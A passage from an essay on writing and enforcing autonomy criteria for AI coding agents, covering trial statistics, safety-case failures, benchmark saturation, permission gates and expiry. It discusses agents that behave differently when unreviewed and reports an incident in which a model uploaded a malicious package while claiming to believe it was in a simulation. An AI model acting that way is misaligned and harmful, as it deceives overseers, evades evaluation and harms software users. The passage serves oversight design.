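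An improvement caused the damage here, as it did with the purer Fogbank. Nobody has altered the schedule or falsified the log. The limit of four was reasonable for reviewers who saw the whole page, and the engineer who chose it had no reason to mention the tool.

Likewise, the people who write an autonomy schedule may not know which condition made their criterion work. They can reduce the risk of losing that condition by recording the circumstances in which they set the criterion, including some that seem irrelevant: who reviewed the changes, with what tools, how many a day, and from which version of the model. No such list can be complete, however, and it may omit the condition that matters.

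A comparison is more reliable. When the company introduces the new tool, some engineers can review a few weeks of changes with the old tool while others review the same changes with the new one. If the first group finds nine faults and the second finds four, the company can lower the limit or make the new tool load the page. The Fogbank engineers did something similar when they began adding the impurity deliberately. Comparisons take time, so a company that changes its software every month cannot run one for every change. It should probably save them for changes to what reviewers see or how long they look, since these directly affect the count.

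### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, to investigate, and his report, *The Nimrod Review*, came out in 2009.

He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during mid-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* summarizes his finding that design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 all played a crucial part, and that earlier incidents should have alerted people to the danger. Haddon-Cave (2017) explained in *Zen and Safety Cases* that the crew could do nothing because the fire broke out in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

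The Nimrod had a safety case, a document that is supposed to identify the ways a machine could cause a disaster and show how its operators control each of them. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team prepared it between 2001 and 2005, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. It therefore had the named authors, years of work and outside adviser that a checklist might require.

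Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the most important dangers. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his judgment that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk, and that the crew would then have lived. This can't be proved, but it is plausible, because safety cases exist to find hazards such as fuel close to a hot pipe.

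The failure occurred partly because the people involved thought the aircraft was "safe anyway", since it had flown successfully for some 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how the work became an exercise in documentation instead of analysis. It also quotes Lord Cullen, a judge who led other British disaster inquiries, as saying that safety cases were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

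Haddon-Cave also looked for causes higher in the organization. *XV230 Chapter 13*, the review's chapter on these causes, covers concerns raised in 1998 about keeping the Nimrod airworthy, the reorganizations that followed a strategic review that year, and the financial pressure of the period. He found that years of cuts and restructuring had diluted responsibility for airworthiness and distracted the ministry from it.

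The reorganizations did not cause the design flaws, which were all at least nine years old by 1998. It is also unclear whether anyone in the ministry had ever understood the fire risk and then forgotten it. Haddon-Cave also blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism, which are different from losing knowledge. The ministry had weakened its ability to examine an old aircraft critically, but it still produced a safety case, the document that should result from such an examination. Someone who looked only at the paperwork would have seen an improvement, because the Nimrod had no safety case in 2000 and had one in 2005.

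### What a complete file can hide

The evidence that a company collects before it promotes an agent is a small safety case, and it can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that three years and two reorganizations after the coding company adopted its schedule, the head of engineering has never reviewed an agent's changes. A contractor compiles the promotion file from the logs, and an outside adviser confirms that every field has an entry. The latest file is a proposal for sampled review of the account pages, and it lists 400 changes, two of them undone, and no outages. Customers now use a form on one of those pages to change their bank details. The engineers who would have noticed that risk and objected work on other teams, and the file has no field for it.

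The good record makes this harder to see, much as it did with the Nimrod. A clean run of 400 changes is strong evidence against frequent faults but only weak evidence against rare ones. If each change independently had a 1 in 400 chance of causing an outage, the agent would still complete 400 changes without an outage more than a third of the time (0.9975⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Someone has to think about how rare, serious harms could happen, because the log will not contain them until after they have happened.

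A complete file can therefore hide the loss of the judgment behind it, so whoever checks a schedule needs to look at more than the file. They can ask the person who signs a promotion to explain, without notes, the worst thing it could cause and which evidence makes that unlikely. They can also check whether the process has ever changed a decision. If three years of files have never led anyone to refuse a promotion, delay it or add a condition, people may simply be filling in the form. The agent may also be very good, so this is only a reason to look closer. An outside adviser should read a sample of the agent's actual changes, since confirming that the file is complete would not have uncovered the bank-details form.

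## Writing criteria that a stranger can apply

The coding company's rule about 400 changes is one sentence long, and most of its gaps come from being so short. It doesn't define an undone change, explain the limit of four, or name the tool the reviewers used. The engineer who knows the answers can fill these gaps by writing a longer entry while still at the company.

Suppose the company now wants to let the agent merge its changes to the help pages (add them to the live website) without human review. The engineers would accept this once they have shown that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the agent's merges do harm. The agent merges about 100 changes a week. A complete entry in the autonomy schedule has eleven fields, and for this promotion it might read as follows (the details are invented):

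| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Constraint | An engineer must approve each change to the help pages before it goes live. Promotion removes this approval. All other checks stay. |
| System and tasks | Release 3.2 of the agent, including its model, instructions and tools. Text, pictures and layout of the help pages. No forms, account pages or payment code. |
| Evidence | A log of 2,995 reviewed merges, each marked harmful or harmless. A merge is harmful if the agent's own version would have taken a page down, exposed private data, or told customers something false about prices, safety or their accounts. |
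| Test | Engineers read every change during the trial, in a tool that shows the finished page. The count starts on a date announced beforehand. A harmful change counts even if an engineer fixes it before it goes live. Each release gets one trial. |
| Threshold | No harmful merges in 2,995, which shows a rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. At 100 merges a week, that rate would mean about five bad pages a year, which the support staff can handle. |
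| Deciding authority | The head of engineering, in writing. If the post is vacant, the chief technology officer. If neither post exists, nobody may promote the agent. |
| Demotion | Full review returns after any harmful merge, any change to the model, instructions or tools, or the addition of a form to the help pages. Engineers look for harm in customer complaints and in a random fifth of changes after they go live. |
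| Expiry | Full review returns twelve months after promotion, unless the deciding authority renews the permission on new evidence. |
| Assumptions | Merges are independent. The tasks and the model stay the same. Reviewers notice harm. The agent behaves the same way when nobody will review its work. |
| Alternatives rejected | The approval rate, because reviewers fix changes before approving them. A benchmark score, because it would soon be out of date. A limit of 1 in 100, because it would allow a bad page every week. One harmful merge in 4,742, because the trial would take 47 weeks. |
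| Open doubts | Reviewers may miss advice that is subtly wrong. Nobody has checked whether the agent is less careful when it can tell that no review will follow. |

### What goes wrong when a field is missing

If the entry doesn't name the constraint being lifted, people may know that the agent has earned more autonomy but not which checks to drop. One team might drop only the engineer's approval, while another also drops a security scan that nobody meant to remove. If the entry doesn't name the release, people will trust a new model because of a different model's record. If it doesn't name the tasks, somebody will eventually use the agent on the account pages, where customers change their bank details.

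A successor who finds "below 1 in 1,000" with no description of the evidence has to guess what to count, and people will argue again about half-reversed changes. The entry above avoids this by basing the count on the harm the agent's version would have done, regardless of how much of it an engineer reversed.

If a criterion omits the test, two honest people can get different results from the same agent because one of them uses the tool that displays only the altered text. Someone who wants the promotion can also look at the log first and start the count just after the last bad merge.

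Published schemes often lack a threshold for granting more autonomy. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) describes three levels of autonomy for medical systems and states what a system may do at each one. But a system reaches the top level only after "convincing confirmation of safe and stable behavior". The paper gives no number for this, so a manager with a deadline will be convinced sooner than a cautious one.

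If the entry doesn't name who can approve a promotion to greater autonomy, the decision either stalls or falls to whoever has the administrator's password. Naming a fallback approver is just as important, since the authors can't predict the next reorganization.

Without a demotion rule, a promotion is permanent in practice, because a later manager would have to make a case for restoring review. Even if software applies the rule automatically, the company still needs a way to find harm. If the agent does harm five times a year, reading a random fifth of its changes will catch about one case, so the company would depend mostly on complaints.

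If everybody forgets the entry, the expiry date brings back review, and somebody has to find out why. Without an expiry date, the agent would keep its permission. Expiry dates cause some needless review, and may get people into the habit of renewing permissions without looking at them.

The last three fields hold most of the rationale record. Without the assumptions, nobody will realize that buying a new review tool is relevant to the agent's autonomy. Without the rejected alternatives, a new manager will eventually propose the approval rate, which looks simpler, and no one will remember why it was rejected. Without the doubts, a successor will trust the entry more than its authors did.

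All of this has to stay short enough for people to read. *Architecture Decision Record*, a guide to a format software developers use, recommends keeping to one page and linking to any supporting material. The entry above would fit on one page.

### Where the number 2,995 comes from

Let p be the share of the agent's merges that do harm. Each merge is harmless with probability 1−p. If the merges are independent, the probability that n of them are all harmless is

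(1−p)ⁿ

The company wants an agent right at the limit, with p = 0.001, to have no more than a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. It therefore sets (1−p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1−p) = −2.9957 / −0.0010005 ≈ 2,994.2

Rounding up gives 2,995. A more harmful agent would have an even smaller chance of passing. Here, "95 percent confidence" means only that an unsafe agent has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. It doesn't mean that an agent that passes has a 95 percent chance of being safe, since that also depends on how many unsafe agents the company tests.

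A well-known shortcut, the rule of three, puts n at roughly 3/p, or 3,000 merges. It works because the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1−p is close to −p. Conversely, n merges without harm show that the rate is below about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule for samples of more than 30.

Small samples are weak evidence of a low failure rate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) criticizes a rule that promotes an agent after ten clean approvals, because someone chose the number ten without deriving it. By the exact formula, ten clean approvals cannot rule out a failure rate of 25.9 percent. The coding company's older criterion is also weaker than it looks, because four undone changes in 400 show only that the true rate is below about 2.3 percent.

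The 95 percent confidence level is also a choice. As *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* points out, the rule of three works only at that level, but the exact formula works at others. At 99 percent, the company would need 4,603 merges. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) bases the amount of evidence required on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Under its model, a regulator who thinks that deploying an unsafe system is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, and who starts from even odds, needs at least 9,204 tests for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. When the harm is a few bad help pages, 95 percent seems enough, but the authors should still write down why they chose it, because a successor can't work that out from the number.

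One harmful merge changes the sum considerably. The probability of seeing at most one is

(1−p)ⁿ + np(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹

and this falls to 0.05 at 4,742 merges. A single failure therefore adds 1,747 merges, or more than 17 weeks of work. The table compares three possible trials, each of which an agent right at the limit would pass 5 percent of the time:

| Harmful merges allowed | Merges needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 3,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
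|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 37% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 53% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 65% | 97% |

The company's trial is the shortest of these, but it would reject about a quarter of agents that are ten times safer than required. An agent only slightly better than the limit, with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,100, would pass the first trial about 7 percent of the time. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same statistics to systems trained by trial and error, also warns that the number of tests needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit.

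The company has to choose a row before the trial begins. Suppose it plans for no harmful merges, sees one, and then extends the trial to 4,742 merges. An agent right at the limit now has two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5 to about 7.6 percent.

Unlimited restarts are worse, because if the count goes back to zero after each harmful merge, an agent right at the limit will eventually produce 2,995 clean merges in a row. This takes about 19,000 merges on average. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* includes a similar calculation for low-risk work such as documentation, where the acceptable failure rate is 10 percent. An agent at that rate takes about 202 approvals on average to get the required 29 clean runs in a row. The entry therefore allows one trial for each release.

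Testers who want to check their results along the way need a different method. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for when to stop testing that limits the chance of stopping too early. However, the rule measures the probability of a failure that testers have not seen before, not the total rate of harm.

### What the calculation assumes

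The formula assumes that merges are independent, but changes to help pages seldom are. If the agent copies a wrong phone number onto 60 pages, the log will contain 60 harmful merges from one mistake. Counting similar harmless changes separately is more dangerous. If 2,000 of the 2,995 merges correct the same sort of typing error, they provide almost no evidence about how the agent would write a new page. Counting each batch of similar harmless changes as one case is crude but errs on the side of caution.

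The tasks also have to stay the same. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often don't match the mix of situations a system will work in. A trial can have the same problem if the company launches a new product in week 31 and the agent, which has mostly been correcting old pages, starts writing refund rules.

Keeping the model unchanged is probably the hardest condition to meet. At 100 merges a week the trial takes 30 weeks, so a company that changes its model twice a year would never finish one. It could instead give a new model several thousand old requests at once and have engineers review the results. The engineers would have as much to read but wouldn't wait as long, although the old requests may no longer match current work. The company could also accept a looser limit, since a limit of 1 in 300 takes only about 900 merges to test.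 Carrying the old model's count over to the new one would be less work than either option, but the formula doesn't support it.

The log only contains the harm that reviewers notice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report that a drug caused no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If the company's reviewers catch half of all harmful changes, 2,995 clean merges in a row show only that the true rate is below about 1 in 500, and the company would need about 5,990 to show that it is below 1 in 1,000. The company can estimate the share its reviewers catch by slipping known faults into their queue and counting how many they find. Large companies also miss problems. Anthropic disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its classifiers (automated filters), according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk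 Report* (2026).

Finally, the agent has to behave the same way whether or not people are checking. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that a trial measures the failure rate under review, while the company needs to know the rate without it. No number of reviewed merges can establish that rate, because an agent that is careful only under review would pass a trial of any length. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, acknowledges that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

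A model's account of whether it is in a test isn't conclusive either. Anthropic investigated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public site from which most Python software is installed. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. But there was clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions.

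The coding company can reduce this risk by keeping the agent from knowing which changes engineers will read. It can't eliminate the risk, which therefore belongs among the open doubts.

### Why benchmark scores go out of date

A benchmark, a standard set of test problems with a public score, seems like an easier basis for a criterion because the company wouldn't have to define harm or read thousands of changes. The criterion could be that the agent qualifies once its model scores 50 percent on a certain test.

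ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, shows how quickly such a criterion can lose its meaning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all its environments and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. A threshold of 50 percent would have seemed very strict. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A manager who applied the rule after that would promote an agent for passing a test that had become easy for the best models, without learning anything about its work on the website.

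The same model scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup. If the criterion had given only the benchmark's name and a threshold of 90 percent, the agent would have qualified by one score and failed by the other, and a reader could not have told from the criterion which score counted. An entry that uses a benchmark must therefore specify its version, the setup, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts.

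Private tests also become less useful as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a blog post about the company's report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based evaluations have saturated, meaning that models score too highly for the results to distinguish more capable models from less capable ones. The problem is easy to overlook because someone who inherits a saturated test can still run it and record a pass.

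If the authors need a benchmark, they can state what ability it is meant to measure and at what score people should stop relying on it, so that a successor can look for a replacement. A count of harmful merges stays useful longer because it measures the job itself, though it will also need revision if the job changes.

### Fixed thresholds and written arguments

Anthropic has responded to the ageing of tests by relying less on tests chosen in advance. For future levels of AI capability, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* calls a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and focuses instead on the argument a developer should make about the risk from its systems. In 2024, the company had already replaced prespecified evaluations with a requirement to make a case. It said that predefined tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that its most accurate tests change too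 often for its board to approve them in advance.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe another of the company's reasons. Under the old policy, crossing a capability threshold would have required very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. An autonomy schedule creates the opposite incentive, to declare a threshold met too early, because meeting it removes a constraint and saves money. A fixed number makes a premature declaration harder.

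Even precise wording needs interpretation. Anthropic's policy still has a threshold for AI that automates AI research, and one way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, probably because of that automation. In July 2026 the company revised the definition after people asked whether it would apply if overall progress was steady but would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic decided that it would not, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". People who knew the threshold's purpose were still there to answer the question, whereas a successor with only the earlier text would have had to guess.

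Written arguments depend even more on the people who read them. Anthropic concedes that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. A careful reading can also require information that isn't in the published text. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Some of that was necessary because of the redactions, and some of the questions may have been minor. But someone who buys a model from a bankrupt developer may have nobody to ask.

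It also matters who judges the argument. Williams and Freund came to see the new risk reports as a real gain in transparency, but they noted that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting, and that the company would be "grading its own homework". A reader who wants the promotion can honestly find a weak argument persuasive. It is harder for that reader to misjudge a log that shows three harmful merges when the entry allows none.

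For the help pages, a fixed threshold seems clearly better. Harmful merges are common enough to count, each one does limited damage, and a new head of engineering can apply the rule on the first day. Counting doesn't work for rare disasters. Showing that a system causes a catastrophe in fewer than one in a million uses would take about three million trials without one, and nobody would accept the failures needed to measure the rate directly. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* puts the limit of existing practice at a much higher harm rate, 1 in 10,000, for which its cautious regulator would need 92,097 tests. For rare disasters, the only option is an argument, for example that the system has no access to anything it could use to cause one.

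Many promotions fall between these cases, and for them the company can require both that the agent meet the threshold and that someone explain in writing why the promotion is safe. It makes sense to refuse a promotion when the explanation is unconvincing, even if the agent meets the threshold, but not to let a good explanation make up for a missed threshold. This will sometimes hold back a good agent because the threshold was badly chosen. The remedy is to change the threshold openly, with reasons, rather than make an exception for one agent.

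### Two formats to borrow from

Nobody has to design such entries from nothing. Medical regulators and software developers already use formats that cover different parts of them.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new application when a manufacturer makes a significant change to a medical device. This can mean repeated applications for AI devices, because manufacturers retrain them often. A 2022 law lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer may later make the planned changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. Such a plan is similar to an autonomy schedule, but it covers changes to the device rather than changes to its human supervision.

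The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) divides a plan into three parts: a description of each planned change; the methods for making and testing it, including acceptance criteria set in advance; and the benefits and risks. A table shows which methods apply to each change. The plan has a version number. It should also state that the manufacturer will not make a change that fails its criteria if the failure can't be resolved, and will record the failure.

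The invented examples in the guidance are useful because they show where a permission ends. In one, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan covers the retraining, but the manufacturer has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, so it must apply again. In another, a patient monitor that could only detect instability unexpectedly becomes able to predict it after retraining. The manufacturer can't advertise this ability under the plan, because the plan has no tests for prediction. An autonomy schedule would benefit from a few examples like these, particularly of cases that nearly qualify.

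Such a plan preserves some of the reasoning, since the FDA suggests that manufacturers explain the clinical considerations behind their acceptance criteria. But it has no field for rejected alternatives and no expiry date, and demotion comes up mainly in a question about whether there will be criteria for rolling back an update. The plan also gets much of its force from the FDA's authority, because departing from an authorized plan can make a device illegal to sell. A company that departs from its own autonomy schedule is usually accountable only to itself.

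Software developers have a much lighter format, the architecture decision record, which Michael Nygard proposed in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). Nygard was concerned about newcomers who come across an old decision without knowing the reasons for it. They can accept it blindly, which is bad if circumstances have changed, or reverse it blindly, which may damage something they didn't know it protected. A new manager who inherits a constraint on an AI agent is in the same position.

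Each record covers one decision in a page or two, and the author writes it as if talking to a future developer. It has a title, the context, the decision, its status, and its consequences, including the bad ones. Developers keep the numbered records beside the code and never reuse a number. When they reverse a decision, they keep the old record, mark it as superseded and point to its replacement.

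Nygard reported that six to ten developers had joined or left projects that used the records, and that all of them appreciated the context. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the trial had lasted only about three months and the developers could presumably still ask the authors.

The original format has no place for evidence, a threshold or an expiry date, because a decision about how to build software doesn't usually depend on passing a test. Compared with the eleven fields, the two formats look like this:

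| Field | Change control plan | Decision record |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | A planned change to a device | The decision |
| System and tasks | Yes, in detail | Loosely, in the context |
| Evidence, test and threshold | Yes, in detail | No |
| Deciding authority | The FDA authorizes the plan | Only a status, such as "accepted" |
| Demotion | A question about rolling back updates | No |
| Expiry | No | No |
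| Assumptions | Partly, in the assessment of risks | In the context |
| Alternatives rejected | No | Not in the original format |
| Open doubts | Partly, in the assessment of risks | Partly, in the consequences |

A company could take the middle of its entry from the FDA and the reasons from the decision record, but it would have to add the expiry date itself. *The Markdown ADR (MADR) Template Explained and Distilled* (2022) describes a popular later version of the decision record, which fills another gap by including the options considered. A template in YAML, a text format that people can read and software can process easily, has also been available since March 2026. A program could reject a YAML entry that has no expiry date, but it couldn't check whether the reasons were good.

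## Building the criteria into permission systems

An autonomy schedule restrains an agent only through settings, such as an account that can't merge code or a payment tool that requires a second approval. If nobody connects each written entry to its setting, an engineer can change one without changing the other, and the agent's real autonomy will be whatever the setting allows.

### What a working gate needs

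The software has to store a separate level for each task, so that the coding company's agent can have level 2 for help pages and level 0 for payment code. A permission check, which runs outside the agent, looks up the level whenever the agent tries to act, then allows the action, blocks it or sends it to a human. Only a promotion routine can raise a level, and only after it receives the evidence that the entry requires and a recorded decision by the person named in the entry. A log records each check and each change of level, with the evidence, the decision-maker and the version of the entry that applied.

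A permission system should check an agent's authority immediately before an action takes effect. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* shows why with an example from share trading. A system approves an agent's order and queues it, but new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit before the order goes out. If the program that empties the queue treats the approval as final, it will send an order that the agent no longer has permission to make. The paper's solution is a version number that goes up whenever the agent's authority changes. An approval given under version 41 is void under version 42, and the agent has to request approval again. The tests covered only simulated trading.

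The log is useful as evidence only if it separates what the agent reported from what a person or program checked. *Soei* examined 45 real coding sessions and found that 58 percent of the to-do items that agents marked complete after editing had no proof of completion. A promotion count based on those reports would have been badly inflated. The paper's log also makes tampering visible. Each record contains a hash (a short code computed from the record's contents and the previous record's hash), so altering an old record breaks every later link. This works best if somebody outside the team keeps a copy of the latest hash.

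A company can require human approval and log agents' mistakes before it has settled on a criterion for autonomy. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents run scientific computing jobs. Agents may read files and edit the user's own workflow without asking, but a human approves every job they submit. The developers record failures and corrections so that they can later decide whether an action, such as resubmitting a repaired job, is reliable enough to run unattended.

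### Promotion and demotion in the Digital Apprentice

The clearest published rule for changing an agent's level of autonomy is in *The Digital Apprentice*, which sets a separate level for each skill. The agent starts by only observing, then writes drafts in a sandbox, where a supervisor reviews all of them. At the next level, its outputs can have effects outside the sandbox once a human approves them. At the top level, it works alone under monitoring, and a human steps in for exceptions. A human can authorize the move from observing to the sandbox after a set number of sessions, but every later promotion has to satisfy a formula.

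The formula uses the correction rate, ρ, which is the share of outputs in a window (a fixed number of consecutive outputs) that a human had to correct. The agent moves up one level only if all of these hold:

- ρ(now) < ρ(three windows ago)
- ρ(now) ≤ the correction limit
- either no validated quality scorer is available, or a large enough share of the outputs passes it
- a human has explicitly authorized the promotion

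The table applies the two correction tests to four invented agents, with a limit of 5 percent:

| Agent | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Passes both tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 12% | 10% | 6% | 4% | Yes |
| Steady | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | No |
| Flawless | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | No |
| Not improving, but its reviewer gradually stops reading | 12% | 8% | 2% | 0% | Yes |

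The flawless agent fails because the check requires improvement, and zero is not less than zero. That requirement may make sense for an agent that starts as a beginner, but someone who inherits the code would need the rationale record to tell whether its authors meant to hold back an agent that never needed correcting.

The last row is a more serious problem because, as with unmodified approvals, a better rate may only mean that the reviewer has stopped reading. The paper recommends monitoring reviewers and giving them occasional planted errors, but the formula has no term for either, so a company that copies it has to add one.

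The condition about the scorer is also risky because it no longer applies if the company stops paying for its scorer, which makes promotion easier. A safer rule would be that once an entry requires a scorer, a missing scorer counts as a failed test.

The software demotes the agent automatically if its correction rate rises above a set limit, or if unfamiliar inputs make the system too uncertain. The agent can regain its level only by meeting the whole formula again and receiving a new human authorization. This asymmetry is cautious, and it also helps a schedule survive a reorganization. If the post that authorizes promotions is vacant, no agent can be promoted, but the software can still demote agents.

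The two limits need to be some distance apart. Suppose an agent's true correction rate is 5 percent and each window has 50 outputs. If the demotion limit is also 5 percent, chance alone will push the agent over it in about 46 percent of windows. With a demotion limit of 10 percent, this happens in about 4 percent of windows, or roughly twice a year if each window lasts a week. A higher limit would cause fewer needless demotions, but a real decline would take longer to detect. The paper gives no values for either limit, so each company has to choose them and record why.

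Its evaluation doesn't help with that choice, because it didn't test promotion or demotion. The developers gave 40 to 60 prompts to each version of a system based on a Qwen model, and a Gemma model scored the answers on six qualities. The average score was 0.717 when the system could only look things up in an expert's writings, and 0.957 after the developers turned those writings into explicit guidance. When the prompts moved to a new topic, the average fell to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. The paper reports no confidence intervals or significance tests, and describes the pilot as an illustration. The pilot suggests that software can detect and repair some losses of quality, but provides no evidence that an agent promoted under the formula would deserve its new level.

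### Letting permissions expire

Automatic demotion in this design depends largely on evidence that the agent is performing poorly. If management dissolves the review team, the correction rate falls to zero because nobody is making corrections. The automated quality checks might still catch a decline, but if those stop too, the agent keeps its level.

The expiry date in the entry closes this gap by returning the agent to the stricter level unless somebody renews the permission. If nobody does, reviewers spend more time on the agent's work, but the safeguard stays in place. The permission check should compare the expiry date with the current date every time the agent acts, because a nightly program for lowering expired levels could also fail and leave them in force.

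*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (July 2026) proposes grading robots from T0 (no substantiated claim to trustworthiness) to T5 (trustworthiness that operators maintain as conditions change). A level applies to one robot configuration doing certain tasks in a certain environment, and it reflects current evidence rather than a permanent status. Operators may downgrade the system when evidence expires, monitoring becomes unavailable, an incident remains unresolved, or the configuration changes. Before each task, the system checks that the evidence behind its permission is still valid. The proposal leaves thresholds and renewal conditions to industry-specific standards, so it doesn't settle how long evidence should last.

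Permissions can be set to expire within an hour. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), an agent that needs extra access receives it as a lease, for example 60 minutes to read something or 20 minutes to change it. The system that issued the lease withdraws it, so expiry doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) handles long-running work through repeated renewals, each of which is logged. Such designs still seem unusual. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, found almost no mechanisms for revoking permissions dynamically or letting them expire.

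Microsoft's software for managing employees' access already lets an administrator choose what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond to an access review. The system can leave the user's access unchanged, remove it, approve it, or follow its own recommendation. An agent's extra autonomy should be set to end if the reviewer doesn't respond.

### What expiry costs

A permission can lapse because its owner was on holiday, and engineers then have to review changes that were safe. If several permissions expire on the same day, the extra work may overwhelm the reviewers, so it helps to stagger the dates and send warnings beforehand. The open-source browser project Chromium gives its experimental settings, called flags, a grace period. An expired flag is off by default, but for two more versions of the browser people can temporarily turn it back on before it is removed. An autonomy schedule could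 similarly return to the stricter level on the expiry date and give the deciding authority a few weeks to restore the permission through a simplified procedure.

Demotion can also be dangerous if it interrupts the agent. According to the robot proposal, stopping at once may cause harm when a robot is balancing or supporting a person. A coding agent halfway through moving a database poses a milder version of this problem, so the demotion rule should cover unfinished work.

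Reviewers who renew permissions without checking them are probably a bigger problem than needless demotions. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten specialists what share of permissions in medium and large organizations was excessive, and the average answer was 23 percent. In a real case the paper cites, reviewers revoked 1.2 percent. The specialists weren't estimating the figure for that organization, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many reviewers approve whatever they are shown.

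Baumer and colleagues also asked 102 university students to review the permissions of an imaginary marketing department, with "accept", "reject" or nothing selected in advance. The preselected answer affected how many permissions the students revoked, and the design saved time. But the researchers concluded that improving the overall quality of decisions would take more than changing the default.

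Asking people for approval more often may make oversight worse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but Anthropic also thinks the figure shows that approval can become a habit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that people who have to reauthorize too often get tired and grant broad standing approvals.

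The yearly renewal in the help-page entry therefore seems frequent enough, though a task where mistakes are serious may need quarterly renewal. The renewal form should open blank and require evidence gathered since the last renewal. A button that renews everything at once would let people renew without new evidence.

### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Rules in software can keep operating long after people stop understanding them. On 1 August 2012, this cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the loss to a feature that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

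Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. An old feature called Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In July 2012 Knight prepared to join a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

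When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter was no longer there to stop it. The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system had sent Knight staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, which caused them to start running Power Peg too.

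Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC's account, the engineers knew about the Power Peg code and meant to delete it, but they apparently didn't know that it had lost its counter or that one server still had the code. The SEC thought a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses.

Knight's written description of its risk controls was also incomplete and partly wrong, so staff had to spend considerable time correcting it before they could review the controls. They disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed.

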